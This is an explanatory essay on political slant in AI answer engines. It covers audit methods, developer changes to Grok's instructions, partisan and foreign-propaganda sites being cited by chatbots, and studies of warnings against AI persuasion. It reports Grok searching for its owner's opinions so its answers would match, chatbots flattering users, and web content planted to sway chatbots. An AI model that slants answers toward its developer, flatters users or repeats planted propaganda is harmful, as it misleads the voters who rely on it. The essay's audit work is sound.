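The evening news gave millions of people the same stories in the same order. Answer engines could also give many people similar information. Google has about 90 per cent of the search market, and its AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users in 2025, according to *Answer Engines Redefine Search* in Communications of the ACM. But answer engines could also split the public, because people ask different questions, different engines use few of the same sources, and ChatGPT's memory shifts answers slightly towards the user's own party.

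But even when sources overlap little, the issues may be the same. Stefan Geiß, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared the issues during Norway's 2025 election campaign. When users asked conventional questions, chatbots emphasised much the same issues and candidates as search engines and news websites did. The main difference was that chatbots gave the major parties roughly equal attention, while the news media concentrated on the large ones. When a question included personal information, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots emphasised different issues and parties.

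Geiß also ran a small survey of voters and concluded that the effect was low at the time, because few people used chatbots and most of those who did asked conventional questions. Memory features may increase the effect, since they can supply the personal details without the user typing them.

Personalised summaries can widen the split between parties without changing the national average. Suppose, again for illustration, that 60 per cent of one party and 40 per cent of an equally large rival party support the speed limit. If the summaries move each party's readers by 0.14 standard deviations in the direction their party already leans, support among readers becomes about 65 per cent in one party and 35 per cent in the other. The gap grows from 20 points to nearly 31, but overall support stays at 50 per cent, so researchers who look only for a change in the average would find no effect.

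The closest evidence on how a split might affect people's priorities predates today's answer engines. *Hey Google, What is in the News?* surveyed 352 Dutch news users every day for a week in October 2021. They got their news mainly from Google Assistant, Facebook or the website of the public broadcaster NOS. Each day they listed the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important in the news. On most measures, Google Assistant users were less likely than the others to name the issues that topped the day's lists, while Facebook and NOS users hardly differed from each other.

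This fits the idea that an assistant gives people less of a shared agenda, although the researchers had expected Facebook users to agree least. But people chose their own channels, and those who ask a voice assistant for news may already have had unusual priorities. The researchers also compared participants' lists with one another, not with the news each channel delivered, so the study can't show that any channel's news shaped its users' priorities.

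### A test of agenda-setting itself

No study appears to have compared an answer engine's ranking of issues with its readers' ranking, as McCombs and Shaw did for the press, or tested whether the engine's answers change which issues people think are important.

Researchers could build the test from existing methods. A few weeks before an election, they would ask participants to rate the importance of eight or ten issues and to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Participants would then ask an engine one question a day for four days, and a browser extension would control the answers. Two groups would ask open questions about the election. One would see the engine's real answers, and the other would see the same answers with one prominent issue removed. A third group would ask about something unrelated to politics. The researchers would repeat the survey 24 hours after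 the last answer, as in the New Haven experiments, and again a month later.

If the engine sets the agenda, the group that read about the removed issue should rate it higher than the group that didn't, while ratings of unrelated problems stay level. To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the researchers would need up to about 1,600 people per group. They should vary which issue they remove, in case people already rate one near the maximum, as the New Haven viewers did with inflation.

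Such an experiment would still make people ask a question that many would never have asked. A second experiment could let people search as usual and hide the overviews for half of them, as Agarwal and Sen did, but also ask all participants how important they consider various issues. The measured effect would be smaller and harder to detect, because most searches have nothing to do with politics, but it would be much closer to the effect on the public.

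An experiment on the news media offers a model for measuring effects on a whole population. Researchers arranged for news outlets to cover chosen topics at random times, then tracked public discussion. According to Axios' *How news can drive our conversations* (2017), discussion of a topic rose by 19 per cent. A New York Times article on fracking and drinking water, whose timing the researchers did not control, raised discussion of water quality by 300 per cent the next day. Ethan Kaplan, an economist who was not involved, noted that such effects may be short-lived. People can also talk about an issue more without considering it more important, so a survey would still be needed to measure how important they think it is.

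Google could run a similar experiment by withholding election overviews in randomly chosen places and weeks. Outside researchers would have to rely on the dates when companies launch their products. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this approach to study visits to Wikipedia. It compared the English edition with the German and French ones, because AI Overviews became a default part of Google in the United States in May 2024, before they did in most of Europe. Agarwal and Sen object that other events at the time could have affected the editions differently. That objection would be much stronger for a study of which issues people consider important, since a war, a recession or an election in one country can change people's priorities there within days.

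## Finding where a slant comes from

Suppose an engine's answers consistently favour the 20 mph limit. The lean may come from the model's training, from the company's instructions to stress safety, or from search results written mostly by the limit's supporters. Readers would see the same answer in each case, but the company would need a different fix. To find the cause, an auditor changes each of these in turn, keeping the others fixed, and checks whether the lean changes.

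### Possible causes and their tests

A model gets its general knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word in enormous collections of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers that people or other models have rated highly. As *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* points out, the rating guidelines involve many judgments about what makes a good political answer. After training, the company can add standing instructions and filters. Each answer can also depend on the model's searches, the pages they return, the order of those pages and the user's stored details.

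| Possible cause | Test that isolates it | What can spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Switch search off, and ask the same question in several languages | Later training and instructions still operate without search |
| Later training on ratings | Compare a model before and after that training | Companies often release only the finished model |
| Developer instructions | Run the same model with and without them | Public copies may be incomplete or out of date |
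| Searches the model writes | Replace them with a fixed set of searches | Outsiders can't always see or control the searches |
| Pages retrieved | Give the same pages to several models | The models may share a lean |
| Order of the pages | Shuffle the pages and ask again | Answers also vary by chance |
| User memory | Switch memory on and off, repeating each setting | The model may still know the user's name and location |

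NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in Nature in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The pattern held for other countries with little media freedom. The researchers attribute it to governments' control over the text available in those languages. Company instructions are a less likely explanation because they would have to differ by language.

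Ratings are harder to isolate. Fulay and colleagues did it by training their own reward models, but an outsider can't retrain ChatGPT.

An auditor can separate the effect of the pages from the effect of the model by swapping pages between two engines. Suppose engine A's answers lean 0.30 towards the speed limit and engine B's don't lean at all. The auditor saves the pages that each engine found and gives both sets to both models.

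| Lean towards the limit (invented) | Pages A found | Pages B found |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B's model | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Swapping the pages changes the lean by 0.20 or 0.22, and swapping the models changes it by 0.08 or 0.10. On average, the pages account for 0.21 of the gap between the engines, and the models account for 0.09. Outsiders can usually save only the pages that an engine cites, so the split would be approximate.

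The pages behind an answer also depend on the searches. Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, collected 3,861 answers about political parties in the United States and Japan from three systems. When an answer cited few primary sources, the search results behind it tended to contain few too. They conclude that the search step affects the mix of cited publishers more than the model's choice among the results does. Giving the systems different user profiles had little effect on that mix, which fits the Princeton audit's finding that memory slightly shifted the slant of answers but not their sources.

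### The same articles for every model

In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) had every model answer from the same articles. They wrote 1,907 questions about news events and paired each with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. A program split short answers based on each article into single facts, then flagged a fact as slanted if only one side's article supplied it and including it could sway readers. It flagged about 5,200 of the 71,400 facts. The researchers then gave each model all three articles and checked which facts appeared in its answer.

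The models repeated many of the slanted facts. Llama 2 7B, for example, included 55 per cent of those from the left, 57 per cent from the centre and 60 per cent from the right. An engine that uses its sources this evenly will still produce a lopsided answer if it retrieves two articles from one side and one from the other.

Lai and colleagues conclude that models selectively amplify some sides' slant, but their figures provide little support for this. In the main test, four models repeated right-leaning slant more often than centrist slant, but the gaps were only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points and none was statistically significant. Running a model again could change its rate for one side by up to 7 points. Several newer models repeated centrist slant most often.

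The order of the articles may also matter. According to the paper, they were joined in the order left, centre, right. If that order never varied, a model that neglects the middle of a long text would seem to neglect centrist articles. The labels are also uncertain, because the five people who checked a sample agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted (κ = 0.46).

### What the model already knows

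*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI answers with Google's results and then tested how much a model relies on what it learned in training. The questions were about products and services, not politics. For 1,000 requests for rankings, such as the most reliable smartphones, the overlap between the sites that AI systems cited and those in Google's top ten ranged from 4 per cent for GPT-4o to 15 per cent for Perplexity. On consumer electronics, forums and other user-generated pages made up 34 per cent of Google's sources, 8 per cent of GPT-4o's and 1 per cent of Claude's. The AI systems also cited newer pages. The median page about cars was 148 days old for Claude and 493 for Google, although the researchers could date fewer than half of Google's pages.

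These differences could come from the search step or the model, so Chen and colleagues ran further tests on GPT-4o alone. They collected web snippets for each question and had the model rank the options. Then they shuffled the snippets, told the model to use only the snippets, not its prior knowledge, or swapped the names of two options throughout the text, and had it rank the options again. The table shows how many places an option moved on average.

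| Change | Well-known options (such as cars) | Lesser-known options (such as local law firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets shuffled | 2.30 | 4.15 |
| Snippets shuffled, prior knowledge forbidden | 1.52 | 0.46 |
| Two names swapped | 2.60 | 4.63 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies on web pages for unfamiliar brands, but mostly uses them to confirm its existing assessments of familiar ones. The direction of the results fits this, but the rankings of familiar brands were not very stable. If the lists had ten entries, two random orders would differ by 3.3 places on average, so a change of 2.30 for familiar brands is large. The paper also doesn't report how far the rankings moved when the inputs stayed the same.

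The name swap is harder to interpret. A model that followed the snippets exactly would swap the two options' places and leave the rest alone, moving the average option by only about 0.7 places. The actual changes were much larger, which suggests the whole list was unstable. Checking whether the two swapped options traded places would have been a better test.

Counting the options that a model lists but the snippets don't mention is simpler and gives better evidence of prior knowledge. On average, 16 per cent of the options in GPT-4o's rankings of well-known products appeared in none of the snippets. When GPT-4o listed Toyota in answer to questions about SUVs, the brand was missing from the snippets 6 per cent of the time. For Infiniti, the figure was 73 per cent.

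If politics works the same way, a slant on immigration is more likely to come from the model, which was trained on millions of words on the subject, while a slant on a town's speed limit is more likely to come from the few pages about it. An auditor can test this by giving the model balanced pages on both subjects and checking which slant remains.

### The page styles that AI Overviews favour

An engine can also favour pages for reasons unrelated to their viewpoint. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *When Content is Goliath and Algorithm is David*, collected about 10,000 websites from Google's AI Overviews and ordinary results. The overviews tended to cite predictable text, in which each word is close to what a language model would have written next. Predictability made little difference to a page's ordinary ranking. The cited pages were also more similar to one another in meaning than the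 top ordinary results were.

Google might have designed AI Overviews to prefer such pages, or the preference might come from the model. To find out, Ma and colleagues gave search questions and the text of web pages directly to Gemini, the model behind AI Overviews, and controlled for the order of the pages. The same preferences appeared, so Gemini can produce them without Google's search system. They could still be a design choice, because Google also trained Gemini.

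When the researchers had Gemini rewrite the pages before summarising them, its answers cited more sites and contained more varied information, which supports the idea that style had been keeping some pages out. Ma and colleagues did not measure political slant, but a preference for predictable, similar pages could plausibly disadvantage a minority view that uses unfamiliar terms. An auditor could test this by writing the same argument in two styles and comparing how often each version appears in the answers.

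### Developer instructions and the Grok changes of 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case of a developer changing a chatbot's political answers. In May 2025, Grok began posting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions that bypassed its review process. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. The company reversed the May change and promised to publish Grok's instructions and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

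Later changes to Grok were official. Fortune (2025) reported in July that new instructions told Grok to assume that some media information was biased. The chatbot then told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes another case, in which Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk objected and promised a fix by morning, and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates.

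Single answers vary by chance, so the New York Times ran a more systematic test. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that journalists put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its developer interface, repeating them under the instructions xAI had used at different times. According to FlowingData (2025), the updates had by 11 July moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral.

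This test comes close to isolating the effect of the instructions, because the questions stayed the same and xAI had published the instructions. But putting old instructions into a newer model would not exactly recreate the old product. The leftward shifts also suggest that instructions are an imprecise way to control slant, since instructions meant to push a model to the right can still move some of its answers to the left.

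Published instructions help other researchers too. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing ideological bias, used Grok 4's published instructions as the neutral baseline in an experiment. They were neutral only in the sense of being unaltered, because they already let Grok ignore a user's demand for a particular answer format on subjective political questions.

Without such access, an auditor can often detect a change but not explain it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal), Grok 3's answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2 when it took a position. Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 across three requests for its view, and still adapted its answers to conservatives. The shift matches Musk's public views, but according to the paper,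 outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended it or it was a side effect of other training.

A developer's lean can also reach its competitors' answers through the web. xAI's language model writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives the example of Ohio's 2019 abortion law. Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally, while Grokipedia introduces the governor as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. An auditor who found Grokipedia's emphasis in another company's answers would need to remove its articles from the retrieved pages to see whether they were the cause.

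### Partisan sites that look like local news

Political groups also publish websites that look like local newspapers, sometimes called "pink slime". Analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how often chatbots cite them and published the results in Politico Magazine on 25 September 2026 as *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 per cent of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7 per cent of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

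The rates ranged from 70.8 per cent for ChatGPT to 29.2 per cent for Grok. If each chatbot answered the same number of prompts, those rates represent 17 and 7 answers out of 24, and the gap between Copilot (54.2 per cent) and Claude (50 per cent) is a single answer. The prompts involved 12 partisan sites, six from each side, so 48.2 per cent is not an estimate for election questions in general. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings beside chatbots' sources.

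Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent. The gap could reflect a preference for the left or a larger supply of left-leaning articles, since NewsGuard notes that the progressive networks published much more often during the period. If they had published about three times as many relevant articles, chatbots with no preference would have produced the same gap. An auditor could separate the two explanations by dividing each side's citations by the number of relevant articles it had published.

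NPR found a similar network with unknown operators. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited it in 19 answers about competitive House races, roughly half of those tested. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in the district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first and linked to the Beacon. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting the sites. Both companies' systems can reach the same web, so they probably differ in how they rank or select pages.

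### Foreign propaganda

Governments can also try to influence answers through what they publish. In March 2025, NewsGuard said that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was flooding the web with false claims to influence chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran a broader test using 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. They asked four search engines and six chatbots with web access two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

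*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots correctly debunked propaganda stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them at all in 12 of 180 answers (7 per cent). Search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15 per cent), with every relevant link on the first page repeating the false claim uncritically. The 62 AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links. Google's AI Overviews usually debunked the stories, but Bing's summaries usually did not.

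The comparison with search engines needs some caution. One of the four engines was Yandex, which is Russian, and its results may have raised the search engines' failure rate. The questions came from only 15 stories, so the answers are not independent. Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the "failed" responses included useful context and links.

In some of the partly correct answers, the order of information could mislead readers. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Meta AI did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation, so a reader who stopped early would have missed the warning.

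NPR also found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results linked to them, which suggests that the chatbots did better because of how they used their sources. For Claude, though, state-aligned sources were more common in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded. Those sources may have misled the model, or the stories may have had little reliable coverage.

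Counting citations alone would give a more alarming picture, because an answer can cite a Russian outlet to say that its claim is false. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026), for example, summarises a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, which found state-aligned propaganda in 57 per cent of answers about global conflicts.

Gaps in coverage can do as much damage as propaganda. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93 per cent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 per cent of those that none had. The fact-checks may have helped the models, but fact-checkers also tend to choose prominent stories, which reliable outlets are more likely to have covered.

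The developer matters as well. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports another NewsGuard audit, in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53 per cent of the time. That result alone can't show whether censored training data, later training or company instructions were responsible.

### Intended and unintended slant

Readers can rarely tell from the answers alone whether anyone meant to slant them. Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, as if the company had ordered it to, but its published instructions contained no such order. Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* reports that the programmer Simon Willison thinks the model inferred that its owner's opinions were relevant. xAI similarly explained in mid-July 2025 that, when a user asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that xAI had built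 it and searched for what the company or Musk had said so that its answer would match.

Evidence of intent has to come from outside the answers. An instruction that names a political position is direct evidence, and so is a public promise to change a particular answer, followed by that change. Internal records of why a company altered its training or ranking would be even better evidence, but outsiders seldom see them.

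An auditor also has to ask who intended the slant. The operators of partisan news sites want to influence voters, while a chatbot that cites those sites may only be retrieving pages that match the question. Whoever rewrote Grok's instructions in May 2025 presumably meant to change its answers, although xAI says the company did not intend this.

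## Reducing slant and informing readers

If a company finds that its engine's answers favour the 20 mph limit, it can change how the engine produces them or warn readers about the slant. Lawmakers can push for either, and they can also require the company to open its records to outsiders.

### Changing how the engine writes

The easiest remedy is a neutrality instruction, such as telling the model to describe each side in words that side would accept. A company can add one in minutes, but the results vary. In the Stanford study of perceived slant, a small change to the prompt made answers seem more neutral. In Alessa and colleagues' tests, an instruction to be unbiased did not reduce framing changes, and instructions meant to push Grok to the right moved some of its answers to the left. An instruction also can't make up for a viewpoint missing from the retrieved pages.

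To test an instruction, an auditor could save the source pages for a few hundred questions and have the model answer each question several times with the instruction and several times without it. Blinded judges would then rate the answers. Some of the questions should have settled answers, because the main risk is false balance. A model told to be neutral may start writing that experts disagree about whether vaccines cause autism.

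Another remedy is to give each part of the sources a fixed amount of text, so that one page or one long opening can't take over the summary. The company still has to decide what counts as a part. Suppose the engine has 100 words for the speed-limit answer and the same five pages, four by opponents and one by supporters. The opponents' pages contain three different arguments in total, and the supporters' page contains two.

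| Rule for dividing 100 words (invented) | For the limit | Against the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each page | 20 | 80 |
| Equal space for each distinct argument | 40 | 60 |
| Equal space for each side | 50 | 50 |

Each rule can be abused or work badly. Giving each page equal space favours groups that publish many pages, such as the networks of partisan sites that pose as local news. If each side gets equal space, a fringe view gets half the answer. Any fixed allowance gives a minor passage as much room as an important one. The fixed allowance that Alessa and colleagues tested did not lower their measure of how much summaries favour the start of a text.

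A company can also require the model to list the main positions on a question and include each one. An auditor can check this by having people from both sides list the arguments, then comparing their list with the model's answers. But if each position takes 25 words, four positions fill a 100-word summary and leave no room for evidence. A summary can also mislead if it lists positions without indicating their relative weight, as the prose summaries in Govers and colleagues' experiment did. "Most road-safety researchers expect a small effect, while the taxi firms expect none" takes a few more words than a bare list of views, but the reader learns who holds each one.

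Retrieving more pages helps when the missing view never reached the model. Suppose one relevant page in ten presents a minority view. An engine that picked five pages at random would miss that view 59 per cent of the time, and one that picked 20 would miss it 12 per cent of the time. Lai and colleagues found that models repeat slanted facts from every side at similar rates, which suggests that a better mix of pages would change the answers. But engines rank pages instead of picking at random, and reading 20 pages won't find a minority view ranked 50th. A separate search for the case against the limit would probably work better. Reading further down the list also takes more computing and may bring in worse pages, since nearly all the AI-written pages in the *Synthetic Sources?* audit came from outside the most-cited sites.

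### Labels, ratings and links

Most answer engines already label their answers as AI-written. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such a label and a warning about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong lowered trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But it did not significantly change how sure people were that they were right (d = −0.08) or how willing they were to repair the conflict (d = 0.06).

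These null results are less firm than the title suggests. The researchers decided beforehand that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter, but the confidence interval for people's sense of being right extends to −0.19, so a small benefit is still possible.

Source ratings, such as NewsGuard's, could alert readers to a partisan site among the links, but a summary can draw on five highly rated outlets and still omit important parts of the story. An experiment with news articles, *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* (2022), found that a warning before reading and notes marking biased passages both made people more aware of bias, while a label giving the article's political leaning did not. None of these aids had a general effect on attitudes, but the slant of the articles had not significantly changed attitudes either, so there was little effect for the aids to prevent.

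Visible citations let readers check an answer, but few people open them. Links may even make an unsupported sentence look well sourced. Naming the source in the text, as in "a local taxi firm says the change would lengthen journeys", would inform readers who never click. A company could test this by randomly showing readers a version that names the source in the text or one that only links to it, then asking who made the argument.

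### Do warnings work?

The most discouraging evidence on warnings comes from *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Science Advances, 2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people wrote about social issues while an AI assistant suggested sentence completions that the researchers had biased towards one side. The topics included standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

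In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, and that participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views. The researchers warned some people before the task and informed others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

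Orchinik and Rand (2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans and got a different result. They instructed a chatbot to change each participant's mind about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Some participants first read a short warning that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60). Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue made no significant difference, and general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

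The 48 per cent figure averages percentage reductions across topics and conditions, but on a 100-point scale, people moved 8.4 points without the warning and about 2 points less with it, a reduction of roughly a quarter. The true reduction is probably larger, because the chatbot usually argued against people's starting position, and people who first give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time even without being persuaded.

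One possible reason the warning worked for the chatbot but not for autocomplete is that people can see when a chatbot is arguing with them and, if forewarned, can push back. Autocomplete offers an argument while people are writing their own sentences, so they may mistake it for their own thought. The content of the warnings may also matter. Scientific American says the Science Advances warning was about misinformation, although Naaman says participants learned that the AI was biased. People on guard against false statements will find nothing wrong with an accurate text that slants by emphasis.

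People who read a search summary write nothing, so they don't commit themselves to a position in their own words, which should make the effect weaker than with a writing assistant. But a summary is short, appears without being requested and has no visible opponent, much like autocomplete. The views of people who ignored the suggestions also shifted, which implies that seeing biased text can be enough to change views, although these people were still writing about the subject.

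*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) suggests another reason for caution. Participants sorted images of invented tissue samples by colour, first with advice from a biased AI and then alone. Emphasising that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time protected people better than emphasising that it was right 80 per cent of the time, a helpful use of equivalence framing. A general warning also reduced the bias that carried over into the unassisted task. But in the third experiment, participants with AI support still made more errors than those without it, although the warning gave some protection. Those participants could check the AI's advice against the sample, but readers of a summary cannot detect an omission from the summary alone.

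Warnings can also weaken an AI's influence when it is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT instructed to correct it truthfully. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The strongest version of this message weakened the correction's effect by 28 per cent. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 22 per cent of those who read this version reversed their view, compared with 34 per cent of those who read no message. Democrats and Republicans read opposite claims about the same model, so at least one group received a misleading warning. Politicians who call chatbots biased could have a similar effect.

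A warning under every AI summary would therefore weaken good answers along with slanted ones, and people who saw it on every search would probably stop reading it. To measure a warning's effect, researchers should use Xu, Dash and colleagues' mock search page and show people a slanted or a fair summary, with or without a warning. If the warning halved the shift they found, which was about 0.26 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 1,860 people in each of the four groups to detect the difference.

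Readers can also hide AI Overviews in their browser settings, as Voitl and Roth advise. They may lose little by doing so, since Agarwal and Sen's participants were just as satisfied without them. Asking the engine the opposite question is less drastic and can reveal arguments that the first answer left out.

### What companies disclose

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, describes the company's measures for the midterms. ChatGPT took live vote counts from the Associated Press, and information on registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. OpenAI also banned political advertising and the use of its products for mass campaign messages.

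Officials' data is a good remedy for the incomplete answers about voting that States United found, because the engine no longer has to find the facts on the open web. It does not help with questions such as which candidate has the better housing policy. For those, OpenAI relies on its principle that ChatGPT should not conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users in a particular direction. This principle covers omissions as well as accuracy. But the post gives no scores from OpenAI's test of political bias, and the published version of that test excluded web search. Outsiders would learn more if OpenAI published scores with search switched on, a dated list of changes to models and instructions, and a record of the pages that the engine retrieved but did not use.

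### What EU platform law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires some disclosure from the largest services. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, its first such designation of a chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that from January 2027, OpenAI must assess the risks that its service poses to elections, civic discourse and media pluralism, take steps to reduce them, and submit to independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. The designation, made under the EU's Digital Services Act, is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. The Commission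 calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can also answer without searching, and it is still unsettled whether the duties cover those answers.

Google has faced similar questions about AI Overviews. It submitted a risk assessment before launching them in Europe, according to MLex's *Google's AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says*. heise online's *Fewer clicks on the web?* reports that the European Commission was also examining whether AI Overviews were compatible with the media-diversity rules in the European Media Freedom Act.

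The DSA also lets approved researchers request a company's internal data to study these risks, and gives a wider group access to data that is already public on the service. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests for internal data, asking how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the AI Overview. Progress may be slow. An Irish legal commentary on Mondaq describes the process as at a very early stage and notes that companies can contest requests or seek to amend them. The most valuable data for audits of slant would be the questions people really ask and how often each summary appears, because auditors currently have to guess both.

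These duties concern risks across a whole service. They could lead the Commission to press for changes if an engine regularly left out small parties, but they do not give a reader the right to a balanced answer.

### The Munich ruling on false statements

The judgment LG München I (2026), which the Munich Regional Court issued on 28 May (Voitl and Roth wrongly say June), deals with a different problem. It concerns two companies in a publishing group. When someone typed the name of the group's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The companies said that Google had confused them with other firms. None of the linked pages connected them to those firms, and the first article cited did not mention the companies.

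Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it had to act only after notice of an obvious violation. It also argued that the links showed users where the text came from. The court rejected both arguments. The overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google controls the algorithms that produced it and could have checked it against its sources. On the links, the court said that being able to check a statement elsewhere does not excuse the person who made it, and it compared the overview to a front-page headline, which many people read without opening the newspaper.

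Because the overview was Google's own statement, Google could not rely on the DSA's protection for companies that host other people's content. Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that this theory of liability is the unusual part of the case. The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order is a preliminary injunction, and Google said it would appeal, according to the DW news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026).

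The ruling protects identifiable companies from false or unlawfully damaging statements about them, but it creates no duty about what a summary emphasizes. A speed-limit summary that omits the road-safety review makes no false statement and damages nobody's reputation, so nobody could bring the same claim. The court observed that overviews weigh information using a system users cannot see, but it treated this as a reason to attribute the text to Google, not as a wrong in itself.

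Liability for false statements could lead companies to leave more out of their summaries. The safest course for a company is to drop any accusation that might lead to a lawsuit, including true ones, and its summaries would then favour whoever is most willing to sue.

### Would a duty about emphasis regulate speech?

Editors decide what to put first and what to leave out, and democracies mostly don't let the state interfere. In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers give space to candidates they had criticised. An official who ruled that a summary on abortion must open with a particular argument would be taking a side, and the next government could demand a different opening. Governments already take an interest in the politics of AI, as in President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which DiGiuseppe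 and Robison mention.

Supporters of regulation can reply that answer engines do not present themselves as editors. Google told the Munich court that its overviews only passed on other people's information, and OpenAI and Anthropic promise neutrality. A company that says it expresses no views of its own has a weaker claim to protection for expressing them. But the court's reasoning also helps the companies, because if an overview is Google's own statement, Google can invoke freedom of expression to defend it. German law weighs that freedom against the claimant's reputation.

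Some publishers use the speech argument against Google. Foxglove's complaint to the EU and British authorities, *Google's interference with freedom of speech and consumer access to news* (2025), asks them to stop Google from using web content in AI Overviews unless publishers can opt out. That remedy would change what material Google can use, but Google would still decide how to word the summaries.

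Broadcasting is a precedent for regulating emphasis directly. British broadcasters must treat political controversies with "due impartiality", where "due" lets them take the evidence into account. A regulator can watch a disputed bulletin, but an answer engine writes millions of answers that vary by user and by chance. The regulator would have to judge a statistical pattern against a baseline, and people with different politics will disagree about what that baseline should be.

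Requiring companies to publish test results and share data with researchers avoids most of these problems, because each company still decides what its summaries emphasise. A regulator who can call a company's precautions inadequate may still hint at the answers it would prefer, so its requests to companies should also be public. The case for such openness is much stronger than the case for legally requiring companies to balance each answer.

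### A checklist for judging an audit

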